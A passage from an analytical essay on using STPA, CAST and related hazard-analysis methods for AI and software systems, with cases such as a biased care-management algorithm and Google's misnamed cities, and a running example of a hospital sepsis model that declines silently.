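Only the second has been tested on this algorithm. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

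They found this remedy without CAST, and an ordinary root cause analysis probably would have too, since the label is the obvious technical cause. The third recommendation goes further because published results could expose a bad proxy that nobody has thought of yet.

The fourth recommendation is doubtful. Walsh and Schulker point out that it would work only if doctors didn't have the same bias as the model. The study suggests that doctors corrected little of the model's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors may have shared the bias, lacked time or followed the eligibility rules, but in any of these cases giving them more authority would be a weak safeguard.

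None of the recommendations has a deadline or a person responsible for it. As outsiders, Walsh and Schulker couldn't assign either, so the health system would have to finish the fifth step itself.

### A review of 100 AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns across 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm from AI systems. They used cases classified under a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Each incident had to involve a system in which AI played a meaningful role, and a specific person or organisation had to have suffered tangible harm, such as injury or damage, or come close to it. The review covered both physical machines and software-only systems.

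The 100 incidents involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from mobile systems but also from medical decision support. A common cause was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Losses of freedom, income or benefits were also common. These mostly came from systems that support social, judicial and workplace decisions, and the usual hazards were imposing sanctions and withholding benefits.

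An analyst starting a new STPA could use these results as a checklist. The small number of categories is not very surprising, because losses and hazards are meant to be abstract. Almost any collection of accidents would fit under a few headings such as "death or injury". Walsh and Schulker acknowledge that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, but suggest that the unsafe control actions and scenarios may be.

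The selection criteria also exclude most silent degradation. The taxonomy has a separate category for cases with a risk of harm that isn't imminent, and the review left those cases out. A slowly degrading model would usually belong in that category until someone could identify a person it had harmed. The review therefore can't show how common such declines are.

### Wrong city names on Google Maps

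Ruben Barroso, a reliability engineer at Google, had access to the company's records and could compare CAST with a finished root cause analysis. He described the incident in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) and in a 2026 talk with the same title. In the abstract for the 2026 talk, he reports that Google has used CAST on major incidents for three years.

The incident began when Google imported city names from a US Census dataset. The Census Bureau lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)", where "balance" means the merged city and county without the smaller towns that kept their own governments. Google published the dataset after it passed evaluation, and people on Reddit began asking why Google Maps showed "(balance)" next to some cities. Google corrected names by hand and also rolled back the dataset, but the two fixes conflicted. Neither talk mentions a learned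 model, but a learned model can also receive new data that pass every check and are still wrong for its purpose.

In both sets of slides, six states had misnamed cities, but the slides differ on how many had none. The 2025 slides give 44, the number of remaining states. The 2026 slides have "No Problems in 4 States" without explaining the number. These four are most likely the states that Google's specialists checked before publication, since the talk later gives an ad hoc choice of states as a cause.

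If so, their failure to find the problem isn't surprising. Someone who picks four of the 50 states at random has a 59% chance of missing all six with wrong names:

(44 × 43 × 42 × 41) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.59

They would have to check 19 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Checking a few states makes sense only if a problem in one state is likely to appear in all of them, and the CAST analysis found that Google's staff believed this.

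| Root cause analysis | Action items | What CAST added |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation tool couldn't detect wrong city names | Automate the detection of naming problems, explain how to turn on specific checks, flag characters such as "(" and "/", and block large datasets with naming problems | The staff who imported the data didn't know that the tool's default checks were unsuitable for this kind of data |
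| The import policy didn't specify how to sample states | Check prominent cities, send large changes in names for manual review, and assemble a team to review high-impact datasets | Earlier datasets had been uniform across states, so the staff assumed that this one was too and that their policy would catch any problem |
| No root cause concerning the rollback | None listed | Engineers thought a rollback was unnecessary, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible |
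| No root cause concerning growth | None listed | Evaluation, the evaluation tool and incident response had all weakened as datasets grew |

The original analysis listed "quick rollback" among the things that went well, while Barroso found that engineers took a long time to roll back the dataset. Both could be true if the rollback ran quickly but engineers took a long time to decide on it. They weren't sure how widespread the problem was and expected manual fixes to be faster. An investigator who looks only at the events would time the rollback and might not ask why nobody had started it sooner.

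The first analysis also stated that Google "should have" detected the misnamed cities early, a phrase that suggests hindsight bias. Barroso's more useful explanation is that this was the first time Google had imported Census data with city information, so the import team's experience came from different datasets. The team's understanding of the data was reasonable but out of date.

Earlier root cause analyses had also contributed to the problem. According to the 2025 slides, they had given programme managers only cursory feedback about import policies that staff hadn't followed. Incident reports are a source of feedback for managers, so a report that covers only technical causes gives them little reason to reconsider their policies.

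### Controls that weaken with growth

The finding about growing datasets is the closest to silent degradation. Barroso doesn't give their sizes, but suppose specialists always check 200 city names. That is 10% of a dataset with 2,000 names but only 1% of one with 20,000. The check becomes much weaker as the dataset grows, even though the specialists work just as carefully and nobody has changed the policy.

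*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, lists changes that violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis as a frequent cause of accidents. Fixing the evaluation tool so that it flags parentheses would prevent another case like "(balance)" but wouldn't restore the share of names that people check.

### How much CAST adds to root cause analysis

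Barroso argues that the chain of events in a root cause analysis can mislead, because the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next. In this incident, specialists missed the affected states, the dataset passed evaluation, and Google published it. Better specialists might not have prevented the incident, because managers might have overridden a failed evaluation and Google would still have published the wrong names.

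His other reason is that investigators have to choose where the chain begins. They could go back another step and ask whether a specialist in New York knows enough to check place names in Washington state. They often stop sooner because they have found a familiar explanation, something they can fix, or a politically acceptable cause, and sometimes they may have no more information.

Two of the original action items, the review team and the manual review process, are about how people organise their work, so Barroso is too harsh in describing root cause analysis as purely technical. His conclusion that CAST produced much better recommendations is hard to check, because his slides name the three areas that the CAST plan covers (evaluation, tooling and incident response) but not the individual recommendations. The original plan covered only evaluation and tooling, so the clearest gain is the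 attention to incident response.

The comparison also favours CAST because the root cause analysis came first, so Barroso could start from a timeline and facts that others had already collected. The same problem affects an exercise that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran to compare accident analysis methods. One team, whose notes the Joint Research Centre (2018) published, found that CAST gave it much more room for organisational factors than Tripod, a method in which analysts look for barriers that failed. But the team had used Tripod first and already knew the accident well.

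### CAST on security incidents

In *Cyber-Security Incident Analysis by Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST)*, Kaneko, Yoshioka and Sasaki (2021) analysed unauthorised access to the computer systems of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. They describe their study as the first to apply CAST to a cybersecurity incident and conclude that the method is effective for analysing such incidents.

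An organisation can't control its attackers, so a CAST analyst studying a security breach would concentrate on why the organisation's controls let the attack succeed, rather than on the attacker. Kaneko and colleagues had a useful starting point in the institute's own published report on the breach.

### When a slow decline counts as an incident

The Ecosyste.ms summary defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable event that results in a loss. An incident, or near miss, is an event that could have resulted in a loss under other conditions. Both definitions require an event, and a gradual decline may not include one. At the hospital, no single missed patient would prompt an investigation, since the model missed some patients even before the assay changed.

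The care-management algorithm came to be treated as an incident only because researchers studied it. Walsh and Schulker note that a retrospective analysis revealed the disparity, which led them to identify the loss and the hazard. Neither they nor Obermeyer and colleagues identify a particular patient who died or was injured because of a low score. The loss can reasonably be inferred from the number of sick patients who missed out on extra care, but this reverses the usual order, in which a known loss leads investigators to the hazard.

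An organisation can avoid waiting for such a study by deciding in advance what counts as an incident. The hospital could treat any confirmed breach of its minimum detection rates as an incident, even if no one has found a harmed patient. This would give the analysts the hazard and the broken safety constraint they need for the first step.

The rule would cause few unnecessary investigations on the wards. A false breach occurs about once in 500 readings, so ten wards with one reading each per quarter would have a false breach about every twelve years.

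However, the rule does not cover any decline that stays above the minimum. The hospital could catch some of these cases by also investigating broken assumptions. For example, if the laboratory switched assays without notice and the software blocked the results in time, the hospital could learn from the near miss even though no patient missed an alert.

The analysts would still have to build a timeline. For the assay change, it should include the date of the switch and every committee meeting at which members saw the alert count and left the model in use. The minutes may not mention the model, so the analysts would need to ask the members soon afterwards what they had concluded from the figures.

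### What incident records leave out

Analysts outside the organisation usually can't question the people involved. An entry in the AI Incident Database has a description, tags and other basic data, which may be enough to identify a loss and a hazard. But CAST also requires knowing what each controller believed, what feedback they received and what pressures they were under, which news reports seldom cover.

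In the care-management case, Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, along with data on patients' later health. They note that outsiders rarely get this access to commercial systems. But their article contains little about what the administrators or engineers were thinking. Walsh and Schulker mention no interviews with either group in their slides, so their explanations of these controllers' behaviour are best read as hypotheses. Barroso could give a better account of Google's import team because he worked at the company.

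Other methods have similar problems when analysts start from a finished report. Another team in the Joint Research Centre exercise warned that STEP, a method for reconstructing the sequence of events, is meant for use during an investigation. When analysts apply it to a report afterwards, many questions about timing and causes may remain unanswered.

Hospitals' internal records may not be much better. Wong (2021) argues in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that incident reporting in healthcare is ineffective and that detailed analyses often blame frontline staff. An analyst who relied on such reports to study the sepsis model might read that several nurses responded late but find no mention of the laboratory.

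*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) explains why AI incidents are particularly hard to document. A system's behaviour depends heavily on its data and on where people use it, and it can change when developers retrain the system, update its data or make changes after an incident. It is also hard to work out from the outside why a model produced a particular output. To investigate a slow decline, the investigator may need the model version and a data sample from months earlier, which the organisation may no longer have.

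Turri proposes several changes based on aviation and cybersecurity. A mandatory reporting system under federal oversight would collect first-hand accounts that officials could investigate. An anonymous channel would let engineers describe problems without fear of punishment. Both would give CAST analysts more of the evidence they need, but only about problems that somebody has noticed.

A third proposal would help more with silent degradation. Turri suggests recording AI systems in a database before anything goes wrong and linking incident reports to it. Some governments already run registries that list a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and responsible parties. If the care-management algorithm had been in such a registry, its entry might have listed the purpose as "identify patients with complex medical needs" and the output as "predicted medical costs". A reviewer who compared the two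 could have questioned the proxy before any hospital used it.

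## Cost, evidence and limits of the methods

A reviewer can compare two lines of a registry entry in minutes, but an STPA takes days or months. A hospital deciding whether to pay for one would want to know what other organisations spent and what they found. Most of the published figures come from Google, and nearly all come from people who teach or promote the method.

### What Google spent and found

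Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein and colleagues. Falzone, a Google engineer, and Thomas, who co-developed STPA, described a pilot there in a 2021 presentation, *STPA at Google*. According to their figures, repeated in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers worked part-time on the pilot for five months, and the analysis would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

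"Part-time" is too vague to show how much time the two engineers spent. At one day a week, they would have spent two working months between them, and at half time, five.

The benefit is harder to judge. Finding a scenario prevents an incident only if the team takes it seriously and fixes the problem correctly and in time. Anyone who already knows how a system failed can read a loosely worded scenario as a prediction of that failure. The claim also includes no comparison with other methods. Two other engineers using a different method for five months might have found some of the same problems.

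Later accounts report less effort. In their 2024 USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss put it at "engineer-weeks" per analysis and report hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. They don't say how many systems they analysed, how many of the scenarios could have caused an outage, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

Klein and colleagues give a more precise figure of 26 hours of engineers' time for their analysis of the road-closure software. They compare this with the months it would have taken to fix the same flaw in production, in a chart they label a coarse characterisation. The months are an estimate of work that was never done, because Google fixed the flaw before it caused an incident.

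The systems behind these figures differ in size, so the drop from months to days may not mean that Google became faster with experience. The road-closure diagram has four boxes, while a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15, according to Holthaus.

An analysis can also take little time because the team decides to stop early. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), from MIT's Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety and Security (PSAS), describes an analysis of a programme that selects generative-AI training materials for Google's staff. Thomas is the executive director of PSAS. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 person-hours in total. They considered the result accurate but "not exhaustive". A hospital committee could probably manage the same schedule.

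Newcomers also have to learn the method, which Holthaus says Google found hard to teach. In a two-day workshop on control structures, seven participants brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. A later three-day workshop covered all the steps and filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems.

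Training takes a lot of staff time per analysis when few trainees go on to run one. If 20 people attend a three-day workshop and two of them later run an analysis, the organisation has spent 30 working days on training for each analysis, far more than the 26 hours the road-closure analysis took.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas make the broadest claim for STPA. They write that in every evaluation against fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's STAMP workshops, but people who gave up on STPA are probably less likely to present there.

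A few months before the handbook came out, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, reported a less favorable result for STPA, concluding that the two methods gave similar results. They studied a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Some of the team had already applied STPA to this system in a 2014 study, and the team applied FMEA to it for the comparison.

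This contradicts the claim of "many more", but it is one case study of one system, and the researchers set out to understand how the methods differ rather than to count hazards. Sulaman worked on both analyses, so knowledge from the first could have carried over to the second and made the results more alike. The STPA analysis also used an early two-step version of the method.

Sulaman and colleagues used a broader FMEA than the kind that looks only for broken parts. They included software defects, mismatched interfaces, timing and security among the possible causes. Much of the disagreement about STPA's advantage may come from how narrowly analysts apply the older methods. A team that uses FMEA only to list parts that can break will find less than one that also considers how working parts could pass each other misleading information.

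Comparing the lists that two methods produce can't show which items matter. A better test is whether an analysis identifies the causes of real accidents that the analysts don't know about. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which only STPA did so, but give no details. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (Thomas, 2025) describes a similar test. Experts from a regulator choose the evaluation's questions, take a short STPA course, and apply the method to systems already approved through the standard process. A separate team collects records of what went wrong with those systems in operation. The experts then compare the STPA results, the standard results and the actual events.

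Using a separate team to collect the events is a strength. But events that happened after approval are necessarily ones that the standard process didn't prevent. That process may have prevented many other accidents that don't appear in the records. A fair comparison would require the experts to check whether STPA also finds the hazards that the standard process caught.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also has Thomas as its first author. The report includes a notice that it does not constitute the agency's policy, so it isn't an official endorsement.

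None of these comparisons followed a learned model as its decisions got worse. Researchers could design a trial to do this around a case like the hospital's. They would give independent teams the hospital's documents from before the change of assay, and assign half to use STPA and half to use FMEA. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used would then look for any requirement that would have caught the change.

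If each STPA team had a 70% chance of succeeding and each FMEA team a 30% chance, a trial with 24 teams per method would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At 26 hours per team, the 48 teams would need about 1,250 hours, or eight months of one person's work.

### Results that depend on the analyst

Two teams that analyse the same system with STPA may draw different diagrams and therefore find different problems. At the hospital, the outcome could depend on whether someone includes the laboratory in the diagram. Holthaus reports that Google's trainees had major difficulty choosing the right level of abstraction for the controllers, and that people need experience and expert guidance to get good at it.

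STPA's developers answer that training and checking reduce the variation. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas, 2026) attributes projects that go wrong to a lack of both. It also describes how the US Air Force analyzed an AI-flown aircraft in only one to two weeks, so a careful analysis can be quick.

Thomas may well be right about the causes, but if people credit STPA with every success and blame every disappointing result on poor training, no result can count against the method. A trial avoids this problem by fixing the amount of training in advance and including every team's results.

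Older methods also depend on judgement. In an FMEA, analysts have to think of the ways a part could fail and rate how serious each failure is. Dependence on judgement is therefore a weaker reason to prefer another method, but it is still a problem for a hospital that has to rely on one team's analysis.

As a precaution that takes little effort, two people can draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before merging them. If only one has included the laboratory, they will notice at once. In a joint meeting, the more confident person's drawing may become the starting point, and the other may never mention the laboratory.

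### Why nobody can show that an analysis is complete

Klein and colleagues describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Leveson is more cautious. On a slide from one of her talks, quoted in the Surfing Complexity blog post *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she writes that anyone who uses hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe is "using it wrong" and has a futile goal. She recommends using the analysis early, to work out what the design must do.

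*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* is more optimistic. It proposes using an STPA to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy, rests on claims that each loss is prevented. Those rest on claims that each hazard leading to a loss is prevented, and so on down through the control actions, UCAs and loss scenarios to the evidence for each safeguard. The paper argues that this pattern can build confidence that the safety case hasn't missed any causes.

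The pattern helps a reviewer find a listed scenario that has no safeguard, but not a scenario that nobody listed. If the hospital's analysts had never thought of a change of assay, their safety case would have no visible gap, and every claim in it could still have evidence.

With two independent analyses, a hospital can at least estimate how much it has missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch are already marked. If one team finds *n*₁ scenarios, another finds *n*₂, and *m* scenarios appear on both lists, the estimated total is

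*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one team finds 60 scenarios and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are probably still missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious scenarios, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate will also be too low if neither team includes anyone who knows the laboratory, because it will leave out most of the laboratory's problems. The method can therefore show a hospital that its analysis is incomplete, but a low estimate is weak evidence that little is missing.

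### Ranking scenarios without probabilities

STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios without giving the probability of any of them, so a team with a limited budget may not know which to fix first. Most of the scenarios involve software or people, and Leveson and Thomas argue that these don't fail at random in the way a probability requires. Calculated probabilities can be badly wrong for hardware too. In one of the handbook's cases, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

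Such a figure can mislead badly. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours in those two weeks, the expected number of ventings would be 0.001, and the chance of two or more would be about 0.001²/2, or one in two million. If both malfunctions involved venting, a wrong calculation would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

FMEA ranks causes, but the ranking can be misleading. Sulaman and colleagues rated severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, giving a priority between 1 and 125. Their published scale gives a cause a higher detectability score if existing checks are more likely to catch it. A cause with a severity of 5 and a probability of 3 would score 75 if it were obvious and only 15 if it were silent. A team that copied this scale would put silent degradation near the bottom of its list. Analysts more often use the opposite scale, which gives the silent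 cause 75.

A hospital can rank scenarios of silent degradation by the harm they would do before anyone had good evidence of them. This harm is roughly *h* = *k* × *t*, where *k* is the number of additional patients missed per month and *t* is the number of months until there is good evidence. In the table, the hospital's only check is a monthly audit of 20 randomly chosen sepsis cases, and *t* is the number of months until the audit has about a 90% chance of showing that detection has fallen below 80%.

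| Scenario | Additional patients missed per month | Months until the audit shows it | Additional patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assay throughout the hospital | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Change in the mix of patients lowers detection to 72% | 16 | 15 | 240 |
| New assay on the cancer ward only | 5 | About 143 | About 700 |

The smallest decline does the most harm because it lowers the hospital's overall rate by only 2.5 points, so the audit would take about 12 years to detect it reliably. If the hospital instead reviewed every septic patient on each ward and compared the results every three months, it would probably detect the cancer ward's decline after 15 additional missed patients.

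This ranking doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. The hospital can sometimes estimate that from its own records, for example by counting the assays the laboratory has replaced in the past ten years. Such a count is more reliable than a guess, although the rate may change.

Klein and colleagues instead rank 16 mitigations by effort and impact, plotting them on a chart that separates "quick wins" from large projects and "thankless tasks". The chart works well for choosing what to do next month, though placing each mitigation on it still takes judgement. At the hospital, checking the assay code would be a quick win, while reviewing every sepsis case would be a large project.

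### HILLS and the inside of the model

A control structure usually shows a learned model as a single box. Analysts can use it to find that the committee gets no detection rate, but not to find out why the model misjudges a patient. The committee can withdraw a bad model without knowing which of its calculations went wrong, but the developers who have to repair it need more detail.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, offers an alternative called HILLS. It applies HAZOP's guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal structure. Qi and colleagues tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and a neural network to find its dock.

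| Level | Part examined | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data sent from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | Sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling of training images | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Extraction of image features | Imprecise extraction | Wrong output | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |

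Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because these problems cause harm only through the system that uses the model. They redefine some of HAZOP's guide words, so that "less" means too little data instead of too little of a chemical. They also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". Researchers at the University of Liverpool, where most of the HILLS team worked, later used the first four in DeepSTPA.

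The middle level is the most useful because it includes decisions that a diagram of the finished machine leaves out. DeepSTPA's developer errors were its most useful part for the same reason. The entries for the model's interior are more like ordinary troubleshooting advice for neural networks, such as choosing a suitable learning rate, and an experienced developer would probably know most of them already.

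An analyst using HILLS could find the change in the hospital's assay through the deviation "wrong data value", but only if the team had written down which scale the model expects. The deviation "perturbed" wouldn't fit, because Qi and colleagues reserve it for interference by outside attackers, and the laboratory made its change openly and for good reasons. As with DeepSTPA, looking inside the model wouldn't help. The published tables show part of the analysis. Both entries for deployment concern attacks, and no entry covers a change in the vehicle's surroundings after training.

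The three levels also have to be connected, so HILLS looks for causal links between deviations whose guide words are the same or related, such as "no action" and "no localisation". This produces suggestions quickly, but guide words don't reliably indicate causes. At the hospital, a "wrong" blood value leads to "no" alert, and HILLS would miss this link because the words differ. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is subjective and that their linking rule works only in the ideal case where the words are identical.

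Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a conditional probability attached to each link. The network does not yet provide the ranking that STPA lacks, because its probabilities are only illustrative and real ones would have to come from experts. They also leave open how to use the network in practice.

HILLS starts from HAZOP because its creators consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. They didn't test HILLS against STPA, so the choice between the two methods depends on the problem. A developer who wants to know how labelling mistakes could affect a vehicle's steering might start with HILLS. A hospital that wants to know who would notice a decline in a model's performance has more reason to start with STPA, because STPA requires analysts to draw the feedback paths.

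### Keeping the analysis up to date

Any analysis describes the system as it was when the analysts studied it. Vendors retrain models, wards change their routines, and a new manager may stop reading a report. If nobody revises the analysis, the hospital may rely on safeguards that no longer exist.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss complain that software architecture diagrams at Google are almost always incomplete or out of date. A control structure with a dozen boxes for decisions and responsibilities should need fewer corrections, partly because it leaves out most technical detail. Engineers can replace a server or rewrite a program without changing who controls what.

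This advantage also makes silent degradation easier to miss. When the laboratory switches assays, the box for the laboratory and the arrow for blood results in the hospital's control structure diagram are both still correct. Someone who checked the diagram against the hospital would find nothing to change, even though an assumption behind the analysis had become false.

Links between the parts of the analysis make revision easier once someone knows about a change. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that if each claim in a safety case can be traced to an item in the STPA, analysts can see which claims a change affects. At the hospital, an analyst could search for every scenario that mentions the old assay, follow each one to its UCA and hazard, and recheck the safeguards. But the laboratory still has to tell the analyst, as well as the model's owners, that the assay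 has changed.

Regular reviews catch some changes that nobody reports, but they take additional staff time. If a hospital spent 26 hours a year on each of 12 models, it would need 312 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. It could save some of that time by reviewing the assumptions every year and repeating the full analysis only when one of them has failed.

### Using language models to do part of the work

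A language model could draft and update an analysis much faster than people can, but someone would have to check the result. Hong and colleagues used one to analyze the hiking chatbot, and it listed 1,159 hazards in minutes. If a person spent two minutes on each, checking them all would take about 39 hours, longer than Google's whole analysis of its road-closure software took.

A useful trial would measure both how much of a language model's output is wrong and how much it leaves out. Suppose experts list 60 scenarios for a system, and the model lists 100, including 48 of the experts' 60. If the experts reject 30 of the model's scenarios, its error rate is 30% and its omission rate is 20%. The errors take time to reject, but the omissions are more dangerous because a reviewer reading the model's list won't see them.

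Even the omission rate covers only scenarios that the experts thought of. If the assay were missing from both their list and the language model's, the omission rate would not count it. The average also doesn't show which scenarios are missing. A language model that listed every textbook cause but left out everything specific to the hospital could still get a good score.

On Google's podcast, engineers describe STPA as a human-driven process that they are adapting to be more practical. People are hard to replace in Klein and colleagues' version of the fourth step because the analyst turns each UCA into questions, such as why a controller might not act despite seeing a problem, and puts them to people who know the system. A language model could write those questions for the hospital in seconds, but unless it had the laboratory's records, someone who works there would have to tell it that the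 laboratory replaces its assays without notifying the owners of the hospital's model.
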